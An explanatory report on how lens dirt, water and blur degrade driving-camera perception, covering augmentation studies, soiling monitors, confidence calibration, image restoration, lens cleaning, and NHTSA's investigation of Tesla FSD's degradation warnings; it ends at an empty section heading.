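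Deleting random rectangles from training pictures imitates a dirty lens more closely. Hendrycks and colleagues tried it on DeepFashion Remixed, a set of clothing photographs in which other objects sometimes hide part of a garment. The network scored an mAP of 77.6 on pictures like those it had trained on and 41.2 on heavily hidden garments, a gap of about 36 points. Training with deleted rectangles raised the second score by only 1.4 points, to 42.6. Repainting the training pictures in the style of artworks raised it slightly more, to 43.2. The two methods also raised the score on ordinary pictures, by 1.3 and 2.6 points respectively, so little or none of the improvement was specific to hidden objects. These results are discouraging, though garments hidden by other objects differ from pedestrians hidden by mud on a lens.

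On the road, real dirt also stays in the same place on the lens for thousands of frames while the scene moves behind it, whereas software that augments images one at a time draws a new patch for each. A model that processes several frames together could use this to recognise the patch as dirt and fill in the hidden area from earlier frames. It can learn to do so only if the patch also stays still in the training clips.

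### Faults that occur together

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, and Geirhos and colleagues trained on one manipulation at a time, though some manipulations also reduced colour and contrast. Real faults overlap. For example, a lens is often wet on a dark evening with oncoming headlamps. Tests that combined obstruction with windscreen distortion have shown that the effect of two faults together isn't simply the sum of their separate effects.

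The earlier example of a coat and a wall shows why training separately on dirty-lens images and night images may not prepare a model for a dirty lens at night. In daylight, the greasy film cut the ratio between their brightnesses from 3 to 1.8. If the scene is a tenth as bright at night, the values through a clean lens are 0.02 and 0.06, and the ratio is still 3. With the same film, which transmits 70 per cent of the light, and a headlamp adding the same 0.2 of haze, the values become 0.214 and 0.242, and the ratio falls to 1.13.

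Training on dark pictures and on smudged pictures exposes a model to ratios of 3 and 1.8. Neither prepares it for 1.13, where the coat differs from the wall by only 7 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital picture. To reproduce that ratio, the software has to darken the scene first and then add the haze at the strength of the lamp. If it smudges the daytime picture first, darkening the result dims the coat and the wall by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 1.8.

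Covering every combination of corruptions is impractical. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions at five strengths each, which makes 75 versions to test. Combining two corruptions at a time makes 2,625 versions, and combining three makes nearly 57,000. AugMix and similar schemes combine edits at random instead, but a random mixture of rotations and colour changes is unlikely to reproduce the effect of a headlamp shining through grease.

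### How often each fault occurs

Augmentation software usually selects the type and strength of each fault from a simple list, often with equal probability, whereas the faults on a real lens depend on weather, roads and washing habits. This mismatch does less harm in training than one might expect. A 10 per cent share of blurred pictures was enough in the January study, as was an even smaller share in the mixing test by Mintun and colleagues. Including at least some examples of each kind of fault matters most.

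The mismatch matters more when someone has to decide whether the training is worth its cost. If augmentation gains G points on degraded pictures and loses L points on clean ones, it raises average accuracy only when the share of degraded pictures in use is greater than

L / (G + L)

Vasiljevic and colleagues found that training on blurred images raised classification scores by 26.0 points on pictures with the strongest defocus and lowered them by 0.3 on sharp ones. The training therefore improves the average score if more than about 1 per cent of the pictures in use are that blurred. For segmentation, the gain was 19.9 points and the loss 1.8, which raises the threshold to 8 per cent. If 3 per cent of a vehicle's camera pictures were that badly out of focus, the training would improve classification on average but make segmentation slightly worse.

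Average accuracy is a crude guide, because missing a pedestrian when the lens is blurred may be far more serious than misdrawing a few kerbs on clear days. An engineer might well accept some loss of accuracy on clear days if the model misses fewer pedestrians when the lens is blurred.

### Information that never reaches the sensor

Where mud blocks all the light, two different scenes can produce identical pictures. Suppose a person in a dark coat stands on the road in scene A, and the road is empty in scene B. The coat has a brightness of 0.2 and the road 0.5. A patch of mud covers the person's position, and scattered light adds 0.05 there. The values below follow from the dirt model in the first section, ignoring the small change that one person makes to the total light.

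| Transmission of the patch | Picture of scene A | Picture of scene B | Difference in digital steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.100 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 0.052 | 0.055 | less than 1 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | none |

Outside the patch the scenes are the same, so with a transmission of zero the two pictures match in every pixel. The model therefore gives the same answer for both, and is wrong about scene B if it reports a person or about scene A if it reports an empty road. More training, a larger network or better augmentation cannot prevent this error. At a transmission of 1 per cent the person still changes the picture, but by less than one step, which sensor noise will usually hide.

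Training can still teach the model how likely it is that a person is present. If one in a thousand such pictures hides someone, the best possible model will learn to report a probability of 0.001 and mark the road as empty. Its accuracy averaged over all the pictures will be 99.9 per cent, which looks excellent, but it will miss every hidden person.

When mud is pasted onto labelled pictures, the labels still come from the clean version, so they include people whom the mud now covers completely. A detector penalised for missing these people can improve only by guessing from the surroundings, which may produce boxes where nobody is standing. But removing their labels teaches the detector that a muddy area is empty. A third option is to mark the covered area as unknown and leave it out of the scoring.

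Augmentation is better suited to people who are only partly covered. If the legs show below the mud, a model can learn to recognize a person from the legs alone. The person's shadow, the previous frame and a second camera may also help, but a model can use these extra sources of information only if its design allows it.

Blur is an intermediate case. It weakens fine detail before destroying it, which is why training recovers so much accuracy in classification. Vasiljevic and colleagues also found that the original network had much lower confidence in its answers on blurred pictures, and that training on blur restored most of its confidence along with its accuracy. Higher confidence is useful when the answers are right, but it also makes low confidence a weaker sign that something is wrong with the lens.

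### What other kinds of training have achieved

The best evidence is for broader augmentation. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, AutoAugment raised average accuracy under corruption from 77 to 86 per cent and avoided the losses that noise training caused in fog and low contrast. But in their ImageNet tests, it lowered accuracy under zoom blur from 37 to 34 per cent. Mintun and colleagues found that the broader schemes tended to keep more of their gains on unfamiliar corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues found that varied augmentation helped with real blurred photographs but did little for hidden garments.

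Pretraining on very large collections of pictures also helps with blur. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it greatly improved results on both ImageNet-C and the Flickr photographs. Mintun and colleagues tested a large network that other researchers had pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. Its error was 38.1 per cent on ImageNet-C and 39.2 per cent on the dissimilar corruptions, so its advantage hardly depended on the choice of benchmark. The network is much bigger than the ResNet-50 used for the augmentation schemes, so its advantage can't be due to the extra pictures alone.

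Pretraining doesn't guarantee protection against image degradation. In a 2026 study of cell pictures by Kagiyama and colleagues, the large pretrained model UNI still lost 40 per cent of its score under the strongest blur. On heavily hidden garments, a tenfold increase in training pictures raised the score from 41.2 to 43.0, a smaller gain than on ordinary garments.

A network can also gain some robustness from another network. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) trained a small "teacher" network on 15 corruptions, then trained a "student" on clean pictures only to organise those pictures internally as the teacher did. They tested the students on clean pictures and on four other corruptions, including Gaussian blur and a spatter effect. When a teacher trained on CIFAR-10 guided students on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points, about a third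 of what the students would have gained by training on corrupted pictures. The method could save effort where degraded pictures are scarce, but the student can't gain robustness that the teacher lacks.

Physically based rendering can reproduce both the shape of a lens fault and its combination with other conditions. Software that traces light through a drop or film to a simulated sensor can place the dirt at the right distance from the aperture and show a headlamp shining through it. The realism of the result depends on how accurately the software models the dirt. The rain-rendering study from 2020 reported better object detection after training on its rendered images, though it simulated rain in the air rather than water on the lens.

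Real soiled pictures avoid that problem but are expensive to label. Labellers can't draw a box around an object they can't see, so they need a clean view of the same scene, for instance from a second camera beside the dirty one. The two largest collections described so far were made for other purposes. WoodScape's soiled frames are for recognising a dirty lens, and the SIDL photographs are for restoring a clean picture. DirtyGAN, a program trained on real soiled frames to add similar dirt to clean ones, is a compromise between real and simulated data.

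The screen test by Kim and colleagues could provide a direct comparison without a fleet of cars. Researchers could retrain one copy of a detector from that test on digitally blurred pictures, another on pasted drops and a third on rendered drops, then test all three on footage of the same screen filmed through the same wet glass. This would show how much of each gain remains with real water. Putting mud on the glass would test the missing regions as well.

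## Tests of systems that notice, clean or repair a dirty view

Software can often recognise mud on a lens, although no training can recover a pedestrian whom the mud hides completely. A soiling monitor detects from the image whether and where the lens is dirty. The vehicle can then wash the lens, rely less on that camera or warn the driver. Other software tries to repair the image so that the detector can work as before.

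### From a picture to an action

Much of the published work on soiling monitors comes from Valeo, a French car-parts supplier that also produced WoodScape. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) set out the basic design, and *SoildNet* (Das, 2019) described a smaller version that fits on a cheap automotive chip.

Das's monitor divides a frame of 1,280 by 768 pixels into 240 square tiles, each 64 pixels wide. A neural network processes the whole frame and classifies each tile as clean, opaque or transparent. A simple rule then turns the pattern of tiles into an action, such as spraying the lens when most tiles are dirty.

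Giving each tile a single class loses information. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tile that scores 47 per cent clean, 35 per cent opaque, 13 per cent semi-transparent and 5 per cent transparent. The tile counts as clean because that score is the highest, although the three kinds of dirt total 53 per cent. The paper's monitor instead estimates coverage, the share of the tile's area that each class takes up. The estimates were typically off by about 0.10. This method runs about ten times as fast as labelling every pixel, but it uses only 16 tiles per image, so it locates dirt very roughly.

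Besides washing the lens, the vehicle can lower its confidence in anything it detects through a dirty tile, switch off a function such as automatic parking, or tell the driver. Das argues that other software can keep running on the clean tiles. SoilingNet cautions that dirt in one corner might affect a neural network's results elsewhere, because the network combines information from across the picture. Uřičář and colleagues knew of no study of this in 2019. The simulated mud frames of Csikor and Hollósi could help test it, since each has a matching clean frame and researchers could count the objects lost outside the mud.

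### How often the monitors are wrong

Yogamani and colleagues outlined the dirt by hand in the 5,000 public WoodScape frames and tested a small network that named the kinds of dirt in each whole image. The later monitors used larger collections that Valeo has not fully released:

| Monitor | Images | What it judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoodScape baseline | 5,000 | Whole images | Score of 84.5% |
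| SoilingNet | 76,448 | Tiles 64 pixels wide | Found about 99% of soiled tiles; 59–71% of its alarms were right |
| SoildNet | 144,053 | Tiles 64 pixels wide | Recognised 96% of clean, 93% of opaque and 60% of transparent tiles |
| TiledSoilingNet | 105,987 | 16 tiles per image | Recognised 91% of clean, 89% of opaque, 70% of semi-transparent and 58% of transparent tiles |

The last two monitors are much better at recognising mud than water. This is a serious weakness because real water drops badly impaired detectors in the tests by Kim and colleagues. The problem is slightly smaller for TiledSoilingNet than it appears in the table. When it misclassified transparent dirt, it usually labelled it as another kind of dirt, and it classified only about 1 per cent of transparent tiles as clean.

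Das and colleagues found that their monitor often raised false alarms by mistaking clouds and sun glare for opaque soiling, especially on motorways, where a lot of sky is visible. Uřičář and colleagues found that their network often classified motion blur as transparent soiling.

SoilingNet also reports results for whole images. A network trained and tested on all four cameras wrongly flagged only 21 of 29,354 clean frames, but this near-perfect score probably includes pictures from the training set. The paper's test set contains only 7,339 clean frames and its training set contains 22,015, which add up to exactly 29,354. The paper also compares training methods for the same whole-image task, with far worse results. The best method found 58 per cent of the soiling and had a false-alarm rate of 14 per cent.

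In another whole-image test, Uřičář and colleagues trained a network on images from the front and rear cameras, then tested it on those and the two side cameras. It flagged 30 per cent of the clean frames as dirty. About half of the clean frames came from the front and rear cameras, where a network trained the same way had made almost no mistakes, so this one must have flagged roughly 60 per cent of the clean frames from the side cameras. A carmaker that moves a camera or changes the body shape would need to test the monitor again.

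### Nearly identical frames in training and test sets

A monitor can score well on a test by memorising its training images. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* found that WoodScape's public frames come in runs of seven or eight from the same scene and camera, and that frames from the same run appear in both the official training and test folders. A network could therefore be tested on frames almost identical to those it trained on.

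*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras, notes that near-duplicates in both the training and test sets inflate reported accuracy in image benchmarks generally. The researchers kept related frames together when they divided their pictures, then searched for near-duplicates that still appeared in both sets.

Lens dirt makes it harder to keep training and test data independent, because a splash of mud can stay in the same place while the scene changes completely. Two frames from different streets may show the same splash, so splitting the data by scene could still put that splash in both sets. A safer split would keep all frames recorded between one lens cleaning and the next in the same set.

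The monitor in TiledSoilingNet may also have memorised some of its training data. Das and colleagues took one frame every half second, which makes the scenes less alike, but a patch of dry mud looks almost the same from one frame to the next. When they added flipped, recoloured and noisy copies to the training data, the monitor did worse on the validation set. They suspect that their scenes varied too little, so the monitor could score better without the altered copies by memorising.

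*Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* offers a new split of 4,503 training and 497 test frames that keeps each run of frames together. A network that labels each pixel with one of four classes reached 94 per cent accuracy on this split, and a somewhat larger version reached 94.5 per cent. These are the best recent figures covered here. The paper also gives 87.4 per cent for TiledSoilingNet, an older monitor, but the comparison is weak because that monitor used a different and much larger set of images, and the paper treats its four-by-four grid of tiles as tiles of four by four pixels.

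The paper also doesn't measure how much the leak had inflated earlier scores, which would require training the same network on both splits. Faulty labels make the 94 per cent figure less certain too. The researchers found obvious labelling errors in 685 images, ambiguous labels in 519 and inconsistent classes in about 1,375, more than half the collection if the groups don't overlap. They cleaned the training labels but left the test set unchanged to keep comparisons fair, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong because of bad labels.

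### Artificial dirt as training data

Collecting real images from soiled lenses is slow. In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019) describe how Valeo's drivers put a random pattern of dirt on the lens, drove for a while and then repeated the process. Their program, DirtyGAN, instead generates soiled images from clean ones.

It first needs a mask, a map of where the dirt should go. One network learns to compress the hand-drawn outlines of real dirt into short lists of numbers and to rebuild them. If z₁ and z₂ are the lists for two similar patterns, the program mixes them:

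z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂, with α between 0 and 1

Rebuilding an outline from z gives a new pattern that resembles both. A second network, trained on unpaired clean and dirty pictures, then adds dirt only inside this mask. The mask also serves as the label, so nobody has to draw one.

The team tested a soiling monitor on 2,000 real images. Trained on 8,000 real soiled images, it reached 73.95 per cent accuracy. Adding 8,000 generated images raised that to 91.71 per cent, the 18-point gain reported in the paper. Adding the same number of images made by ordinary edits, such as flips and contrast changes, left accuracy below 80 per cent. Training on generated images alone gave only 47 per cent, so they worked better as a supplement to real images than as a replacement.

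This gain is only in detecting dirt. The monitor is better at detecting that mud covers the left third of the picture, for example, but a pedestrian behind the mud is still hidden.

A separate experiment in the same paper measures the damage to scene recognition. The team used an earlier version of their generator to soil 10,000 pictures that already had labels for roads, cars and so on. They then trained one segmentation network on the clean pictures and another on the soiled ones. The scores are average overlap with the true regions, in per cent, and the team repeated the test on Cityscapes:

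| Pictures | Trained on | Clean test | Soiled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoodScape | Clean | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| WoodScape | Soiled | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Cityscapes | Clean | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| Cityscapes | Soiled | 35.5 | 38.0 |

Dirt lowered the clean-trained network's score by 21.8 points on WoodScape, and training on soiled pictures recovered 13.4 of them. On Cityscapes, it recovered nearly all of the loss, which looks too good given that dirt hid parts of the pictures. The same generator made the dirt for both training and testing, and the labels included whatever lay behind it, so the network learned to fill the hidden parts with likely guesses. This works well for a road surface that continues on both sides of a splash, but Uřičář and colleagues call these guesses less reliable and prone to overfitting.

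Other teams have reused the WoodScape dirt patterns. *Occluded nuScenes* lays them over clean driving pictures, softens their edges and blurs the area they cover. The scene still partly shows through the blur, so even a pattern that came from solid mud looks more like a smear of grease.

### Whether low confidence gives a warning

A detector already produces confidence scores. If these fell when the lens got dirty, the vehicle could use the drop to detect the problem and wouldn't need a separate monitor.

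For this to work, the detector's confidence scores must be reliable. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of its boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by grouping predictions with similar confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier gives 60 pictures a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, and gives 40 pictures a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. The gaps are 0.1 and zero, so the calibration error is 0.06.

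Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that such confidence estimates get worse when the test pictures differ from the training pictures, as *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) recounts. Newer methods have reduced the problem but not solved it. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) compared several on small pictures with computer-generated corruptions, including Gaussian blur. Calibration error rose steadily with the strength of the corruption for every method, including the paper's own, which had the lowest error at each strength.

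The usual way to correct a network's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the constant using pictures like those in the training set, so it may be wrong for a muddy lens. Scaling also can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the raw scores don't already do so. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that a detector given unfamiliar pictures may be too confident in bad boxes or not confident enough in good ones.

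Even perfect calibration would not reveal missed objects, which are the main danger, because a detector gives confidence scores only to the boxes it reports. Suppose a scene holds 100 pedestrians. Through a clean lens, the detector returns 100 boxes at a confidence of 0.9, and 90 are right. Mud then hides half the pedestrians, and the detector returns 50 boxes at 0.9, of which 45 are right. Its confidence is as accurate as before, but its recall has fallen from 90 per cent to 45. The detector outputs nothing for the 50 hidden pedestrians, so the system has no low score to act on.

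Results on real detectors support the same conclusion. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a study in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of driving pictures and tested it on another. At the confidence threshold it would use in service, most of the detector's errors were missed objects. In a second study, Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated detectors for street pictures with digitally added fog. The confidence scores improved, but the fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate.

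Confidence is more useful for detecting blur that covers the whole picture. Dodge and Karam, and also Vasiljevic and colleagues, found that it fell as pictures became blurrier, so a long, unexplained drop across many cars and pedestrians could justify an alarm. But on an empty road, a detector has no objects to score, even through a clean lens. A soiling monitor examines the dirt itself, so it doesn't need objects in view.

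### Repairing the picture

Restoration software estimates the clean picture from a degraded one. For *I Can See Clearly Now*, Porav and colleagues built a stereo rig with water on one lens and none on the other, and collected about 50,000 matching pairs of pictures.

They then measured how well a network outlined road markings, scored by overlap with the true markings:

| Picture and network | Overlap |
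|---|---|
| Dry lens | 0.594 |
| Wet lens | 0.396 |
| Wet lens, network retrained on wet pictures | 0.434 |
| Wet lens, picture restored first | 0.544 |

Restoring the images recovered three-quarters of the loss in recognition, while retraining recovered less than a fifth. This is some of the strongest evidence for repair, because the test used real water and measured recognition rather than how the images looked. However, the software processed only about one picture a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in that time. The water also dripped slowly, and Uřičář and colleagues object in SoilingNet that raindrops splash much harder on a moving car.

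In *Desoiling Dataset*, Uřičář, Uličný and colleagues extended the idea to mud. They fastened four cameras in a row to a car's boot, kept one clean and dirtied the other three with mud, muddy water, plain water or cleaning foam, using a toothbrush or a spray can. They made more than 40 one-minute recordings on a small test track at up to 20 km/h.

Restoration helped much less here. The overlap score rose from 0.51 to 0.56 for the road, from 0.74 to 0.77 for lane markings and from 0.87 to 0.90 for kerbs. Nobody had labelled these pictures, so the team used the network's own output on the clean camera as the right answer. Any mistake it made on the clean picture therefore counted as correct. The cameras also sat side by side, so their different viewpoints would lower the scores even if both lenses were spotless. The researchers sampled training and test frames from the same few recordings without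 regard to time, so the software may have trained on near-copies of the test pictures, which would inflate the scores.

The same paper cites a 2019 benchmark in which no existing rain-removal program improved object detection. Later results are better but still mixed. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) restored aerial pictures with computer-generated degradations and recovered 76 per cent of the lost mAP at the looser overlap rule. *Compositional-Degradation UAV Image Restoration* (2026) tested drone pictures, many with several faults at once. The faults cut mAP from 0.54 to 0.10, and the best restoration raised it only to 0.25, recovering about a third of the loss. The two studies used different pictures and detectors, so combined faults alone may not explain the difference in recovery, though they are an obvious possible cause.

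A better-looking picture doesn't guarantee better detection. *RainDancer* (2026) removed rain from video with the help of a second sensor that records changes in brightness. Its pictures were closest to the clean originals, but another program's gave slightly better detection. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) describes a similar finding from 2024 by Gupta and colleagues, who compared restoration with training on real or simulated bad weather.

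Restoration also makes some individual pictures worse, which averages don't show. In *TaskGuard*, Pham (2026) degraded 200 everyday photographs with noise, motion blur, rain or defocus, each at three strengths, to make 2,400 pictures. He ran the same detector on every picture before and after restoration. In 18.1 per cent of cases, restoration lowered the picture's F1 score or caused the detector to miss more objects.

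Restoration sometimes introduced new errors. In one degraded picture, the detector correctly identified a cow, but after restoration it reported a horse with higher confidence. In a photograph of real rain, it reported a nonexistent car after restoration. A driver-assistance system that relies on the detector's confidence would accept both results.

Pham's remedy is a program that selects either the original or the restored version of each picture. It calculates which pixel changes would most affect the detector and compares them with the changes that restoration made. Pham trained it only on noisy pictures, but on the other three faults it cut the share of worsened pictures from 18.3 to 11.6 per cent and kept 98.8 per cent of the detection score that came from restoring every picture. On 198 photographs of real rain, it selected only eight restored versions, which gave 78 per cent of the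 gain from restoring all 198.

No such check can make restoration work behind opaque mud, because the picture doesn't show whether a person is there. The restoration program will usually fill the area with the more likely scene, an empty road. The repaired picture is then more dangerous than the muddy one, because it no longer shows that anything is missing. A soiling monitor should therefore examine the original frame, and software that uses the repaired picture should treat the filled-in area as unknown.

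Earlier frames can supply real information about what the dirt hides. A preliminary test for the Desoiling Dataset masked out part of a video and filled it from neighbouring frames. A car hidden by the mask reappeared in the right place because other frames had shown it. The method can't reveal a child who has been behind the mud the whole time, which is most likely when both the child and the vehicle are standing still.

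### Cleaning the lens

Cleaning is the only remedy that restores the light reaching the sensor. SoilingNet shows a system that sprays warm water to clear ice, and says some systems add an air blower to remove the water left behind. *Let's Get Dirty* also mentions ultrasonic hardware, which vibrates the lens cover. In the Desoiling Dataset paper, Uřičář and colleagues said cleaning systems were still uncommon because of their cost and maintenance.

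The blower matters because a spray alone can wash off mud but leave drops, replacing opaque soiling with transparent soiling, which monitors detect less reliably. Washing also disturbs the camera's view, so a vehicle with overlapping cameras would do better to wash them one at a time.

Heating needs no water but takes time. A layer of ice 0.5 mm thick on a cover glass 3 cm across weighs about a third of a gram. Warming it from −10°C and melting it takes roughly 115 joules, which a 10-watt heater supplies in about 12 seconds if no heat is lost to the air. A car at 50 km/h travels about 160 m in that time.

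Drying off a single drop can take even longer. Evaporating 10 microlitres takes only about 25 joules, but on bare glass a drop of that size occupies less than 2 per cent of the cover. If the heat spreads evenly and the drop receives only the heat from the area it occupies, it takes more than two minutes to evaporate. Heat also doesn't remove mud and may dry it onto the cover.

Vibration can shake drops off without using water or waiting for them to evaporate, but it is less promising for dried mud, which sticks to the glass. Cleaning can't fix a scratch, a defocused lens or dirt on the inner glass, so a controller should compare the picture before and after a wash. If the same patch remains after two washes, it should stop spraying and warn someone.

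### False alarms and the washer tank

Das and colleagues tested TiledSoilingNet on 124,807 clean tiles and 62,491 soiled ones. The monitor flagged 11,180 of the clean tiles as soiled and missed 512 of the soiled ones. Its accuracy was 94 per cent, not counting confusion between kinds of dirt as an error.

A third of those tiles were soiled. Valeo's own researchers call soiling a relatively rare event, so suppose that only 1 per cent of tiles are soiled in ordinary driving and the monitor's error rates stay the same:

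| | Published test | 100,000 tiles in use |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled tiles flagged | 61,979 of 62,491 | 992 of 1,000 |
| Clean tiles flagged | 11,180 of 124,807 | 8,868 of 99,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 91% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 85% | 10% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but nine out of ten alarms are now false. A monitor that always reported a clean lens would be 99 per cent accurate in the same conditions, so accuracy is the wrong figure to compare.

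The effect of these alarms depends on the rule that turns flagged tiles into actions. If errors are independent and one flagged tile out of 16 is enough to start a wash, the monitor would call for a wash in 78 per cent of clean frames. If it takes nine tiles, independent errors would almost never start one. But real errors aren't independent, since one bank of cloud can cover half the picture for minutes. A nine-tile rule would also ignore mud that covered only the four central tiles, where the road ahead usually is.

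The size of the washer tank limits how often a system can clean its lenses. A 3-litre tank would allow 120 washes at 25 ml each. SoilingNet's most favourable figure is 21 false alarms in 29,354 clean frames. At that rate, a monitor making one decision a second for each of four cameras would trigger about ten needless washes an hour and empty the tank in less than 12 hours of driving, even if there were no real mud to wash off. Requiring an alarm to last several seconds would remove brief errors such as glare between trees.

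Das deliberately biased SoildNet towards the clean class to save water. Such a bias can reduce false alarms but miss more soiled tiles, as two of his networks of identical size show. On 100,000 tiles, 1,000 of them soiled, SoildNet would raise 4,386 false alarms and miss 62 soiled tiles. The other network, which mixes information between its internal channels less thoroughly, would raise 822 false alarms and miss 186 soiled tiles. It is the better choice if missing a soiled tile is less than about 29 times as bad as a false alarm.

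That ratio may hold for a wash but not for a decision to keep driving without a working camera. Engineers can use one monitor for both purposes if they set separate thresholds, so that weak evidence of dirt lowers confidence in the camera and only strong evidence triggers a wash.

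## What records of deployed systems show

Bench tests can measure how often a soiling monitor is wrong, but not whether it warns a driver in time to act. The most detailed public evidence on that comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras, and the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The investigation concerns FSD's degradation detection, the software meant to detect when camera input has become unreliable and warn the driver.

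### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. NHTSA learned of all four from reports that manufacturers must file under a standing order. It estimated that the investigation covered 2.41 million vehicles, a count of those equipped with FSD rather than those known to have a fault.

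NHTSA first described the possible defect broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed this to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The narrower version is a fairer test of the software, which can recognise a poor picture and alert the driver even in fog too thick for any camera.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed this preliminary stage and began an engineering analysis. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) explains that this is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, a third more than before, including models from 2025 and 2026. The number of crashes had risen to nine, while the number of deaths remained at one. NHTSA also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

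### Warnings that came too late

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's FSD either did not detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD did not detect the conditions or gave too little warning. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A missed vehicle has no confidence score that could trigger a warning.

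NHTSA doesn't give the warning times, but a rough calculation shows how much time a driver needs. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car travels 42 m before the brakes come on and another 55 m before it stops, a total of 97 m. At a constant 100 km/h, it would cover that distance in 3.5 seconds, so braking alone can't prevent a collision if the warning comes less than 3.5 seconds before the car would hit the vehicle. A driver who has looked away for a moment needs longer.

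On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, then to issue the alert, and then to switch off. These intervals would show which stage is slow. If FSD recognised fog quickly but alerted the driver only several seconds later, Tesla could fix much of the problem by changing the alert, but it would need to improve detection if FSD recognised the fog only at the last moment.

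NHTSA also asks about Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. A driver looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message. The agency's letter does not link this change to any particular crash.

Some of the other requests concern false alarms. NHTSA asks how many right and wrong decisions two versions of Tesla's detection software made, what thresholds they used, and how many of their training pictures showed fog, glare or dust. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real cases. This is the same trade-off as in the tests of soiling monitors, where a network that raised fewer false alarms missed more dirt.

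Warnings also depend on a driver to respond, so a robotaxi without one has to slow down or stop by itself when its cameras become unreliable. In 2025, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about its plans for a driverless system based on FSD and reminded the company of the visibility investigation. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis now operate in eight cities.

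### Tesla's answers

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from 28 November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis of the crashes, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it at the time. Tesla gave the analysis to NHTSA, which has published no other result from it.

"Affected" could mean only that the alert would have come earlier, but still too late to prevent the crash. Even by Tesla's own account, the update would probably have made no difference in the other six crashes. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. The agency is concerned about both the original detection system and the updated version.

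Tesla made a much stronger claim about glare on an earnings call in April 2025, saying it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that, in NHTSA's summary, eliminates the camera degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software works from the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a finished picture. This could help, since a finished picture usually has only 256 levels of brightness and a raw measurement can have thousands. Two dark shapes that differ by a single level in the picture might be easy to separate in the raw data.

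Photon counting could not solve every case, though. Once strong sunlight fills a pixel to its maximum, the reading stops rising and any detail there is lost. In thick dust, most of the light from a car ahead may never reach the camera. NHTSA has asked for test results and for Tesla's assessment of whether photon counting would have helped in each crash. It asks separately about another update, the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", so photon counting may not be the update behind the three-in-nine estimate.

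Tesla has made bolder claims about the system in public than in its analysis of the crashes. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 of these public statements, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has.

NHTSA has also asked for all the material underlying an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek, which openly criticizes Tesla's decision to remove radar from its cars, expects the document to show that Tesla knew cameras alone were less safe. Electrek is guessing from the title, since it admits it doesn't know what the document contains.

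Most of Tesla's answers are not public. Tesla argues in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that releasing its submission would help competitors by revealing how FSD works and how the company investigates crashes, and that hostile people could use the information to damage its brand. Some of this is reasonable, since a rival could learn a lot from a detailed account of the software. But outsiders can't check the three-in-nine estimate without the analysis behind it. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later set of answers has no public version.

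Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August 2026. By early December, Tesla did not appear to have published one, and NHTSA did not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November. According to Teslarati, the release notes describe better speed handling in bad weather but list no change to the visibility warnings. They also describe less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster driving modes, which matters if the system depends on the driver to respond to a late alert.

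### Conditions that the vehicle cannot clear

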